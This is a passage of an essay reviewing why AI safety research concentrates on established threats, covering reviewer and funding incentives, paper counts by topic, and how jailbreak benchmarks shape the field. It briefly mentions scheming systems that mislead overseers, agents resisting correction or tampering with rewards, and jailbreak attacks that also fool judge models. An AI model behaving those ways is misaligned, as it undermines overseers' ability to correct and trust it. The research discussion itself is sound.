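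For AI safety, this distinction may be more useful than novelty alone. A new failure class that is easy to test resembles the ulcer bacterium, and reviewers might gladly accept a paper on it. The paper about AI systems training their successors is in a worse position than Folkman's research, because he at least had experimental findings. Azoulay and Greenblatt also suggest that a cautious funder with a duty to support new ideas may favor "safe" novelty, or projects that look innovative but carry little risk. Conference organizers could make the same choice while sincerely believing that they welcome new threat models.

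Azoulay and Greenblatt can't fully separate the panels' behavior from scientists' choices, because a grant also counted as not renewed if its holder never applied. Most holders probably did apply, since the renewal rate in the 2015 data (35.9%) was close to the success rate of renewal applications that year (34.5%). They also assume that scientists who took risks under one grant proposed similar risks for the next. They don't claim to have found a causal effect.

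Azoulay and Greenblatt have some evidence that the penalty for risky projects is too large, although even a real penalty might be sensible if those projects are worse investments. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones generally led to papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that they had to meet a higher standard. On most measures, the penalty was also larger for new investigators and in more novel areas, where panels have less reason to be confident that a project will fail. But these comparisons use averages. To judge whether the NIH should have renewed more risky grants, one would need to know what those it narrowly rejected would have achieved.

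Teplitskiy and colleagues think Gross and Bergstrom's model explains why journals seem friendlier to novelty than grant panels do, since only researchers with a finished paper have results to show sceptics. Grant renewals fall in between, because the panel judges a new plan but also knows what the previous grant produced. That may be why novelty helped at renewal but hurt at the medical school, where evaluators saw only a short proposal.

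### Work that nobody submits

Scientists who expect a panel to reject risky projects may not propose any. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, a private funding programme, in which 78% said they would change their research substantially if funding agencies' demands didn't constrain them. Some said they would test hypotheses that others considered unlikely to succeed. These are self-reports, and researchers like to think of themselves as bold, but the survey suggests that many choose projects with reviewers in mind.

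Applicants may also put off a proposal until they have done the hardest part. When one NIH institute evaluated proposals to determine protein structures, scientists had a saying, "No crystal, no grant". Growing a usable crystal was often a major obstacle, so the rule favored applicants who had already grown one. The NIH stopped scoring preliminary results separately in 2006, but Stephan and Franzoni report widespread concern that such results still influence the overall score. A safety researcher who feels obliged to build a toy demonstration before describing a threat is in a similar position, and some threats can't be demonstrated that way.

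Choices like these can make a biased conference look fair. Suppose 100 researchers each have an idea for a paper on a new failure class. Fair reviewers would accept 40% of the best 20 papers and 10% of the rest. The actual reviewers are biased and would accept only 30% of the best 20, and the other 80 researchers expect rejection and work on jailbreaks instead. If the conference accepts 25% of refinement papers, papers on new failure classes will have the higher acceptance rate, 30% to 25%, and anyone comparing the two rates may conclude that reviewers reward them.

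Researchers may also avoid new failure classes because they wrongly believe that reviewers are biased against them. Publication incentives would still cause the concentration on established threat models, but through researchers' expectations, and improving the reviews would change little until researchers heard about it. A conference that changes its rules should therefore count submissions as well as acceptances. If the new NeurIPS submission type for ideas too large to validate in one paper brings in many papers that authors had been holding back, expectations were probably part of the problem.

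This caution can outlast the scientists who learned it from reviewers. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that young researchers trained in NIH-funded laboratories may pick up a preference for safe projects from their mentors. They would then avoid risky work without considering how reviewers might respond.

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans studied these choices by treating biochemistry as a network of chemicals. A paper could introduce a new chemical, connect known chemicals for the first time, or return to an existing connection. They counted the first two as innovative and found that the riskiest strategies were rare. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, innovative papers received more citations on average, had more variable citation counts, and were more likely to win awards for their authors.

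Foster and colleagues thought the hope of exceptional recognition best explained why scientists took more risks than the extra citations justified. Their evidence comes from published papers, so it can't show whether innovative work is missing because scientists avoided it, because the experiments failed or because reviewers rejected it.

### After a leading scientist dies

Researchers can learn something about work that nobody submits by watching a field after a powerful figure dies. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the specialties of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar specialties whose leading scientists were still alive.

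After a star scientist died prematurely, the star's collaborators published less in the specialty, while scientists who had never worked with the star published more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Since a premature death has little to do with how promising a specialty is, this shift is good evidence that the star's presence had kept some people out.

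It is less clear how the star had kept outsiders away. Few stars could block rivals directly, for example by editing a journal or controlling grants. The researchers think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a living leader, which suggests that they chose to stay away. But the star's allies could still review papers and proposals, and the study didn't observe rejections, so it can't fully separate outsiders' reluctance from rejection by reviewers.

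AI safety also has prominent people whose views affect what others work on, as Hendrycks said of Anthropic's leadership and mechanistic interpretability. If the field works like the life sciences, outsiders may stay away from a leader's topic or avoid contradicting the leader's account of a threat, even if every reviewer would have treated them fairly. But the evidence from the deaths covers only the stars' own specialties, so we can't tell from it whether famous scientists also draw people away from problems that have no leader.

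### Scientists who use AI tools

Individual scientists can also benefit from choices that narrow the work of the whole community. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), analysed about 41 million natural science papers, using a language model to identify those that relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI papers as a group covered a roughly 5% narrower range of topics than other papers.

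One likely reason for the narrowing is that AI methods work best where data is already plentiful, so they draw people to the same data-rich problems. The productivity figures probably overstate what the tools contribute, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may have adopted them first. Most of the papers also predate AI agents that can carry out research tasks on their own. The study didn't examine peer review, so it can't show whether the narrowing came from authors' choices or reviewers' decisions.

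Access to data could narrow AI safety research in the same way, even if reviewers had no preference between topics. Researchers who study jailbreaks already have large collections of prompts and scored answers that their tools can use immediately. Someone studying chains of successor systems would first have to find a way to produce the data.

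## What published AI safety papers study

It is easier to check whether AI safety papers cluster on established threat models than to check why, because conferences publish their proceedings. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) contains the most detailed count so far. It covers all 69,290 papers with usable abstracts that ten conferences accepted to their main tracks from 2020 to 2025. About three-quarters came from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI (another large AI conference), a fifth from three language-processing conferences, and the rest from three conferences on AI ethics.

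Silva and Oduro counted topics to find out whether AI safety research addresses anti-Black racism. Of the 2,182 papers they classified as safety research, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. They think the field is too narrow in whose harms it considers, but they had no obvious stake in whether it refines old threats or proposes new ones.

### How the papers were sorted

In the first of two sorting stages, a language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro told it to classify doubtful papers as safety or ethics, because the second stage could remove papers included by mistake but couldn't recover any already excluded. The first stage left 3,172 candidate safety papers.

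In the second stage, a related model classified safety as each paper's main goal, one of its main goals or a side note. Removing the last group left the 2,182 papers. The model then assigned each paper one main topic from a list of 19 and recorded the paper's methods and evidence.

Silva and Oduro checked the results by running samples through a model from a different developer. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in the first stage 98% of the time, and on whether its concern with safety or ethics was more than a side note 85% of the time. Most papers passed that second test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement on it was only 0.46. Agreement on a paper's broad group of topics was much higher, at 0.83. One of them also settled 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the original labels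 in 96. None of the 131 concerned a paper's topic, so confidence in the topic counts rests on the two models having classified abstracts similarly.

Safety was deliberately defined narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Social bias in a chatbot usually counted as ethics, and an image classifier's errors on blurry photographs counted as reliability. Interpretability counted as safety if it gave general insight into how models represent information or reason, even in a toy model. That rule includes papers by researchers who may have had no threat in mind, and 37% of the safety abstracts describe no harm.

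### Three topics out of nineteen

Safety research by this definition grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted conference papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The table gives the totals for all six years.

| Topic | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what a model computes inside | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its failures | 422 | 19.3% |
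| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as intended | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | Protect a model from inputs built to mislead it | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | Add filters and other protections | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI on work that people can't easily check | 113 | 5.2% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Measure harmful, biased or unfair outputs | 91 | 4.2% |
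| Agent foundations | Develop theories of goal-directed agents | 37 | 1.7% |
| Multi-agent safety | Study risks from several AI systems interacting | 19 | 0.9% |
| Scheming and deception | Study systems that mislead their overseers | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could help cause serious harm | 11 | 0.5% |
| Model organisms | Train a model to show a suspected failure | 3 | 0.1% |
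| Control | Limit the damage a disloyal model could do | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | Study AI's role in biological threats | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Five other topics | Includes policy, monitoring and auditing | 59 | 2.7% |

The top three topics account for 72% of the papers. Some clustering is normal. Silva and Oduro sorted ethics papers into 20 topics, and the three largest (privacy, the fair allocation of benefits, and social bias) account for 60%. Safety research is therefore more concentrated than ethics research, its nearest neighbour, but not dramatically so. This comparison is rough, partly because about a third of the ethics papers also appeared at ethics conferences, where reviewers have different habits.

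Automated metrics, meaning scores that a program can calculate, appear in 93.8% of the safety papers and 68.5% of the ethics papers. At most about 135 safety papers in six years could therefore have relied entirely on argument, proof or studies of people. A student looking through the proceedings for an accepted safety paper without such metrics will find very few to imitate.

However, most of these topics are research activities, not threat models. An interpretability researcher may be looking for signs of deception, and someone working on alignment training may be trying to reduce sycophancy. Red-teaming comes closest to an established threat model because it includes the jailbreak papers that multiplied once researchers had chatbots to attack and benchmarks to score the attacks. The 72% figure therefore shows that safety researchers mostly do a few kinds of work. To learn whether they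 also worry about only a few kinds of failure, somebody would have to sort the same papers by the failure each one addresses.

The share of papers in the top three topics also depends on how broadly each topic is defined. "Interpretability" covers nearly any attempt to look inside a model, while "biorisk" covers one danger. If Silva and Oduro had split interpretability into five topics, the top three would have held a much smaller share of the same papers.

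### A famous threat with fourteen papers

Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Silva and Oduro point out that the field makes its case to the public by citing catastrophic risks like these.

Scheming is the main topic of only 14 of the 2,182 papers, fewer than one in 150. This is surprising because safety researchers argued about scheming for years before anyone could test for it, and Roytburg and Miller list "deceptive or scheming behaviors" among the concerns that safety research centers on.

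Some of this scarcity comes from the counting method. The classifier gave each paper one main topic, so a paper on detecting lies from a model's internal activity could end up under interpretability. If 2% of the papers in the three largest topics actually belonged in the four rare ones, the rare topics would have about 60 papers instead of 28, which is still under 3% of safety papers.

The choice of venues probably matters more. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. They also left out the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new set of dangerous-capability tests would naturally appear. Work on scheming may be common in all of these.

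Whether a threat model is established depends on the venue. Readers of the Alignment Forum would call scheming established because it has a literature and tests, but a paper on it at a main conference may well go to three reviewers who have never published on the subject. If publication incentives favor established threats, these must be the threats reviewers know, which are not always the ones safety researchers discuss most.

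### The apparent collapse of theory

Agent foundations is the most theoretical topic on the list. Its researchers ask, for example, whether a goal-directed agent would let people switch it off, and they usually answer with mathematics or argument. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. This decline alone doesn't prove that measurable work has driven theory out of the conferences.

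The number of theoretical safety papers rose slightly, from 6 in 2020 to about 8 in 2025. Their share fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282. Silva and Oduro mark the shares as unstable for any year with fewer than 50 safety papers, which includes 2020. Interpretability and monitoring, which they group together, also lost share over the same period, from 55.9% to 32.5%, while the number of papers rose from 19 to about 417.

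Theory papers fell slightly as a share of all accepted papers. The ten conferences accepted 6,946 papers on all subjects in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so agent foundations, which had 6 papers in 2020, would have needed about 17 in 2025 to keep its share. With so few papers at the start, chance could explain a shortfall of this size.

Newcomers' choice of topics, then, needs explaining. About 85% of the safety papers in the count appeared in 2024 and 2025, and hardly any were on agent foundations. Conferences seem to have kept accepting a handful of theory papers every year, while many new safety papers were on topics where researchers can measure something.

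### Other definitions, other counts

Other researchers have defined AI safety differently and reached different conclusions about how narrow the field is. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight types of risk. They found the papers by searching two large research indexes up to November 2023 and following references from 11 influential works. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data, and the smallest with undesirable behavior, which included agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. About 10% of the papers offered algorithms backed by proofs, often with no experiments.

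*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), a summary for policy readers, reports that roughly two-thirds of the AI safety papers reviewed proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce a risk, and that very few dealt explicitly with human extinction. The review was meant to show that AI safety is a diverse field that covers much more than worry about extinction.

This can be reconciled with the newer count. Silva and Oduro would have put most of the work on noisy data in their reliability class, which is separate from safety, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting papers before most of the 2,182 existed. The two teams agree on the point most relevant here, that there are few peer-reviewed papers about AI systems that work against their users or overseers.

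Researchers disagree widely about how to define AI safety, so a percentage of "AI safety papers" means little unless the reader knows who chose the papers. Roytburg and Miller classed 1,882 papers as safety that Silva and Oduro then looked up in their own first-stage results. Silva and Oduro had put only 27% of them in safety, with 31% in reliability and 32% in general machine learning.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) estimated that about 12% of 2025 papers at a similar set of machine-learning and language-processing conferences were about safety, nearly twice Silva and Oduro's 6.4%. They used keywords and a broader definition of safety that includes hate speech and false information. They were concerned about people losing skills or becoming addicted through heavy chatbot use. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025, they found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health. Two dealt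 with addiction and none with the loss of skills.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI by researchers at five companies and six American universities, including preprints and posts on company websites. It classes 1,178 of them as work on safety or reliability. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-stakes topics such as medical use, misinformation and persuasion.

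Researchers who count papers seem to find neglect where they already suspected it. Silva and Oduro found too little on racism, Chalkidis and Søgaard too little on addiction, and Strauss and colleagues too little on products in use. All three may be right, but most possible topics in a field get few papers, so whatever a critic cares about has a good chance of being rare. To call the shortage a mistake, the critic also needs some idea of how many papers there should be on the topic, which can't be worked out from these counts.

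### Importance, access and employers

If researchers simply worked on what they considered most important, there would probably be more than 28 papers on the four catastrophic topics. One could argue that the 761 interpretability papers partly address the same risks, because interpretability is the best way to catch a deceptive system. Many interpretability researchers may have chosen the field for that reason, but this is hard to believe of those whose abstracts mention no harm.

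Limited access to models and data explains some of the gaps. Anyone can attack a public chatbot or examine the internals of a small model whose weights are free to download. To study addiction, researchers would ideally follow users over many conversations, but companies hold those records. Strauss and colleagues call for companies to share such data with outside researchers. Access can't explain the scarcity of agent foundations research, though, because theorists don't need access to a model.

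Employers clearly influence what researchers study. In the same data, company researchers leaned towards alignment and testing, while university researchers did most of the work on bias. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices to commercial incentives and to the view that the model itself is the source of danger. Company researchers have the least need for conference papers, so reviewers are unlikely to be the main reason their work is concentrated in these areas. This is better evidence against the simplest version of the incentive claim than the anecdotes about self-publishing researchers, though it comes from only five companies.

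Silva and Oduro suggest that companies also influence research through the frameworks they publish, which set out the dangers that would make them hold back a model. These frameworks determine which tests get built, and the tests shape which research gets funded and published. But the frameworks they describe concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are close to the topics with 28 papers. Their explanation could still work if companies do this research and keep it in their own reports, but it predicts nearly the opposite of what they found in main-track publications.

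### Tractable problems and publishable ones

Tractability fits the counts best, but it is also the hardest explanation to separate from publication incentives. Chalkidis and Søgaard treat the two together, listing five reasons for the field's priorities: regulation, corporate incentives, how easily a harm can be identified, the appeal of easy problems under "publish or perish", and industry's strong influence over academic research. They acknowledge that the list rests heavily on their own perception, so these reasons are informed hypotheses.

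Their own example, the loss of skills, can be tested. A psychologist could follow two groups of programmers for a year, one with AI assistance and one without, and compare what they can still do unaided. But such a study is slow and needs volunteers, and only about 1% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers used data from participants. The conferences may be missing slow tests as well as untestable threats, since a researcher with a deadline in May would have reason to avoid both.

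Computer security offers some evidence that venues affect what gets published. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security research as attacks on AI systems or defences against them. Of these, security conferences had published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. At AI conferences the ratio was 1.12 to 1, and NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had each published more defences than attacks. If importance and tractability alone decided what gets published, the ratios at the two kinds of conference should be closer.

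Zhang attributes this to incentives, since an attack paper succeeds by breaking one system once, whereas reviewers expect a defence to hold against every attack they can think of. That is plausible, but Zhang has no data on rejected papers, and authors may send defences to AI conferences because they expect a better chance of acceptance there. The conferences also cover different topics. Computer vision conferences, where researchers have long studied images altered to fool a classifier, published far more attacks than defences. Attacks and defences both address known threats, so comparing them can't show how either kind of conference would treat a new failure class.

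Collaborators may also influence which problems newcomers to AI safety choose to work on. Roytburg and Miller divided authors into safety and ethics researchers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one group, though they didn't study topics within safety.

### Submissions that conferences turned down

All of these researchers counted papers that had already come out, so their counts, like most journal records, can't show what reviewers rejected.

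At least for ICLR, a researcher could compare the acceptance rates of conceptual safety papers and those built around a benchmark, because the conference makes rejected submissions and their reviews public on the website OpenReview. None of the counts described here includes that comparison.

Testing whether conceptual safety papers are accepted less often than other papers would be slow, because conceptual papers are so rare. ICLR accepted about 27% of submissions for 2026. If the true rate for conceptual safety papers were 10%, a sample of about 45 submissions would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Collecting that many might take several years, since all ten conferences together accepted only 37 agent-foundations papers in six years. A lower acceptance rate could also mean that the conceptual papers were worse, so a researcher would want independent readers to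 judge the arguments without seeing the reviews.

Tracking a topic such as scheming from preprints through submissions to accepted papers would help explain why it is rare in published work. If its share of safety papers fell only at the last step, reviewers and area chairs would be rejecting papers on it at a higher rate than other safety papers, fairly or not. If it were just as rare among preprints, the explanation would be what researchers choose to work on.

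## How shared benchmarks draw papers to a named threat

A shared benchmark makes a threat easier to study and the resulting paper easier to publish. This is one reason it is hard to separate tractability from publication incentives in counts of AI safety papers. AI safety adopted benchmarks from machine learning, where they have sometimes helped unpopular methods win acceptance. They are much less help to someone trying to persuade colleagues to work on an unfamiliar problem.

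### From a name to a stream of papers

The process usually starts when researchers agree on a name for a threat, such as "jailbreak". The next author can then cite earlier papers instead of arguing from scratch that the problem exists. Then somebody releases a dataset, in this case a list of requests that a chatbot should refuse, so other researchers no longer have to write their own. A scoring rule turns the chatbot's answers into a number, such as the share of attacks that succeed. The first few papers report this number for different defences, and their results become the baselines for later work.

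By then, a newcomer has little left to design. In the earlier example, the authors whose defence cut the attack success rate from 20% to 12% didn't have to invent the problem, the test or the rival methods. Their reviewer could compare the new row of the table with the old ones. If the conference accepts the paper, 12% becomes the figure to beat, and the authors become obvious choices to review the next jailbreak paper. Students also use accepted papers as exemplars in Kuhn's sense.

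*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components of a benchmark for prediction: a problem, a standard dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. The paper about AI systems training their successors has at most the first of these. Its author would have to supply a dataset and a metric before anyone else could add a result.

### How machine learning came to rely on scores

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces benchmarking to the disappointments of early AI research. From the 1950s to the 1980s, the US military's research agency, DARPA, gave a few leading laboratories large grants with few conditions. Researchers often promoted their ideas by solving toy problems and rarely showed that the solutions would work on harder ones. In the 1980s, some DARPA managers lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they watched how nervous the speakers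 seemed and how other grant holders reacted.

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed a speech recognition competition in which researchers would run their programs on recordings they had never seen. Whoever transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. In the first competition, in 1987, a statistical method narrowly beat a system built on hand-written rules, and it won decisively the following year. Linguists who preferred theory had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering".

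Benchmarks can reward unconventional methods, as they did in speech recognition, where the scores helped a method that theorists had looked down on. In 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition competition by a wide margin, after years in which most researchers had favored other methods. But in both cases the organisers had already chosen the problem, and a competitor who thought it was the wrong one couldn't win by saying so. A benchmark can therefore test a new method fairly without drawing any attention to a new class of failure.

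Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking both sped the field up and narrowed it. Researchers could make progress without first agreeing on a theory of intelligence. But over time, a leading score became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at major conferences, and the safest way to get one was to change the current top-scoring model slightly. After 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied while work on the main alternatives stayed roughly level, so the alternatives became a smaller share of the field.

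Benchmarks were only one cause of the narrowing. Neural networks gained more than other methods from graphics chips and very large datasets, and companies such as Google and Facebook had the money to use both. Koch and Peterson discuss all these causes, but they can't tell from their interviews, archives and publication counts how much narrowing benchmarks alone would have caused.

### Many papers, few datasets

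*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how heavily researchers rely on the same datasets. It analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition, using records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to datasets. For each task it calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one.

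The Gini coefficient is the average gap in use between every pair of datasets, divided by twice the average use. Suppose researchers on one task use five datasets 54, 26, 10, 6 and 4 times. The average gap is 24 and the average use is 20, so the coefficient is 24 ÷ 40, or 0.60. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker in language processing, which is the closest of these areas to jailbreak research.

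Most research communities had created more datasets for their own task than they had borrowed from others, yet most papers used the borrowed ones. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded use. When someone builds the first test for a new kind of AI failure, other researchers may therefore keep using the tests they already know, especially if the new one comes from a little-known laboratory.

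These figures describe how researchers choose datasets after they have chosen a task, so they are only indirect evidence that a good dataset attracts people to the task. A more informative study would compare the number of papers on a threat before and after its first benchmark with the trend for similar threats that had none. Koch and colleagues also consider some concentration healthy, because a community has to use a benchmark heavily to find out whether it is good.

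### From altered images to jailbreaks

Around 2013, researchers found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture with changes too small for a person to see. They called such inputs adversarial examples. The threat was easy to standardise and score. A typical rule let the attacker change each pixel by no more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the score was the classifier's accuracy on the altered images.

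In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues cited 70 papers that treated resistance to restricted changes like these as a form of security. They objected that most papers on defences studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. For instance, someone illegally streaming a boxing match may need to evade software that detects copyrighted video. Viewers will put up with an obviously altered picture to see the fight, so the changes don't need to be invisible.

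Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and to give at least one realistic example. Researchers working on spam and malware had already studied more realistic attackers, but the newer literature had developed largely separately. A clear scoring rule had apparently led researchers to write dozens of papers on a threat model that few real attackers fit. The objection didn't apply to researchers who studied adversarial images for other reasons, such as learning how classifiers generalise.

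*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's later turn to language models. This shift is evidence that a convenient benchmark doesn't keep researchers on the same problem permanently. They moved to a messier problem while the earlier one was still largely unsolved, presumably because millions of people had started using chatbots.

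Researchers who moved to the new technology kept many of their working habits, though. They still studied inputs that make a model misbehave, and they soon had new lists of requests and new success rates to compete on. Red-teaming, the topic that includes jailbreaks, makes up 19% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count. Benchmarks may therefore influence what researchers do with a new technology more than whether they move to it.

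### Rando's case against another jailbreak paper

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a blog post presented at ICLR in 2025, Javier Rando complains that jailbreaks are turning into another ImageNet competition. He distinguishes between papers that reveal a new weakness and papers that exploit a known one slightly better. He thinks too many papers modify an attack that already works on certain models and report a success rate 5% higher on the same models.

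Rando's evidence that these improvements matter little is that researchers still test defences with an early automated attack instead of its improved successors. This is suggestive, but researchers may keep the old attack to compare their results with earlier published ones. He doesn't count how many jailbreak papers are marginal. Independent readers could sort a sample of submissions into small improvements and new weaknesses, then check whether conferences accept the first as readily as the second.

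Rando wants accepted papers to break systems whose developers claim they are robust, or to examine threats to new kinds of product. Most of these papers would still refine established threat models. A jailbreak paper is more useful if it reveals a previously unknown weakness in a chatbot's safeguards, but the weakness still belongs to the same class of failure, and anyone with access to the chatbot can test it immediately. Even a conference that followed all of his advice might not accept the paper about successor systems.

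Rando also reports that some colleagues replied that authors are poor judges of their own work's impact, so reviewers should share the responsibility. Others thought that incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but would prefer those people to work on more promising problems. Another reply was that newer systems are harder to attack. He accepts this too, but attributes most of the progress to the extra layers that companies build around their models. He notes that people have still broken every system in some way.

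### Scores that mean less than they seem to

Rando and colleagues say a jailbreak score is harder to interpret than a score for altered images. If a classifier labels a cat as guacamole, everyone can see the mistake, but people disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. What an attacker can type also has no natural limit, so two papers may assume very different attackers.

Many authors have another language model judge the answers. The judge can be wrong, and an attack that works on the chatbot may also mislead the judge. If a defence used the same judge to filter the chatbot's answers, it would get a perfect score even if the answers it let through were dangerous. Companies also update their chatbots without announcing it, so researchers who repeat an experiment may be testing a different system.

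The hypothetical defence paper's 12% and 20% might therefore not be comparable, although they would look just as convincing in a table. Better judging wouldn't fix every such problem. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above leaderboard gains, cites research showing that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement.

A safety score can also improve without any progress specific to safety. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) mentions "safetywashing", a term for misrepresenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. Researchers can check a benchmark for this by scoring many models on it and on general capability tests, then comparing the rankings. If the rankings match closely, an author could report progress on safety just by switching to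 a newer model. The failure the benchmark measures might still be serious, but ordinary commercial development would probably reduce it anyway.

Bennion and colleagues compared the test prompts in five safety benchmarks. The prompts fell into six rough groups, but the groups overlapped, so the exact number isn't very meaningful. The benchmarks covered the groups unevenly. One concentrated on privacy, for example, and another on self-harm. A developer who used only one of these benchmarks could therefore get a good score while hardly testing a harm that another benchmark emphasises.

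### What makes a safety benchmark popular

If benchmarks attract papers, researchers who want to draw attention to a threat might try building a benchmark for it. Chu, Shen and colleagues looked for features that popular safety benchmarks share in *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026). They compared 31 benchmark papers from the two years after ChatGPT's release with 382 other papers on the same topics. The topics were jailbreaks, hallucination (false statements a model presents as fact) and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads).

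The benchmark papers didn't receive significantly more citations than the others, so building a test is not a reliable way to earn academic credit. The comparison may slightly understate how well benchmark papers do, because the other papers came from curated lists and were probably better known than average. Benchmark papers received more stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so they may have been more popular with people who wanted to run code.

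Among the 31 benchmarks, those with a more prominent author tended to have more citations per day. The rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, with prominence measured by the highest h-index among a paper's authors, a score based on a researcher's publications and citations. Papers with working code also had more citations than papers with no accessible code, but code quality made no detectable difference. Chu and colleagues caution that these are only correlations, since prominent researchers may build better benchmarks as well as attract more attention.

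Even well-known benchmarks can be difficult to use. Two doctoral researchers tried to run the code from benchmark papers, allowing up to four hours for setup and debugging, and only 39% of the papers had code that ran without changes. When each laboratory makes its own repairs, papers that name the same benchmark may report results from slightly different tests. Researchers with a new failure class therefore have good reason to release a test that works on the first attempt.

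### A standard jailbreak test

Jailbreak testing is now standardised enough to have numbered releases. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks. The test has 264 prompts divided equally among eleven hazards, including violent crime, privacy violations and weapons capable of mass harm. The researchers gave each prompt to eight AI systems in its plain form, then again after applying known jailbreak techniques.

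The resilience gap is the drop in the rate of safe answers between plain prompts and prompts altered as an attack. On average, the systems gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain prompts and 18.65% of the altered ones, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points. If each system counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero, and three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

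That last result may reflect real robustness, but Maple and colleagues suggest that a system might instead fail to understand an altered prompt, or recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse regardless of the request. They recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores, since a system that does nothing is trivially safe. They also found that the language models used to judge the answers tended to classify safe answers as unsafe.

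The benchmark covers only known classes of attack, which the developers gathered from papers, practitioners and community submissions. It tests single text messages, so it leaves out long conversations and AI agents that use tools. The grade gives companies a reason to work on the eleven listed hazards but not to look for others.

MLCommons keeps the attack prompts private, partly so that developers can't tune their systems to the test. This also makes the benchmark less useful to a student looking for a score to beat, because outsiders can't simply download it and report their own results. The benchmark may therefore influence companies' priorities more than the topics of conference papers.

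### The case for refinement

People already use systems like the ones MLCommons tested. A gap of 7.57 points means roughly one additional unsafe answer for every 13 requests, and somebody has to measure and reduce that gap. Papers about failures that might appear in future systems can't do that, however important those failures turn out to be.

Comparable tests also help to expose defences that don't work, and clear rules make it harder for a defence's developers to dispute that an attack was fair. Gilmer and colleagues report that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner "broke" many of the methods other researchers had proposed for detecting adversarial examples. Rando and colleagues cite studies showing that the first evaluations of some language-model defences had overestimated their strength.

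These defences had passed their authors' own tests, so rules alone weren't enough. Other researchers had to try hard to break them, and a conference had to be willing to publish the resulting papers. Those papers were also refinements, since they proposed no new class of failure. A conference that rejected all papers on established threats would have rejected them along with the papers on marginal jailbreaks.

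Rando and colleagues want more work on narrow problems, at least in scientific research. They think a rough measurement is good enough when a paper exposes a clear and immediate danger in a real system, but that researchers who want to understand attacks in general should choose formal problems like the old limit on pixel changes. They argue that researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving the larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues could accept much of this, since they objected mainly to authors who presented such problems as practical security.

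Benchmarks have also worked despite stronger objections than these. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes how statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, while machine learning researchers put it on the internet, where anyone could tune a model to it. By the statisticians' reasoning, benchmarks should have failed. They may work less well in AI safety, because users soon notice if a speech recogniser with an excellent score can't understand them, but a weak defence may look fine until a determined attacker tries it.

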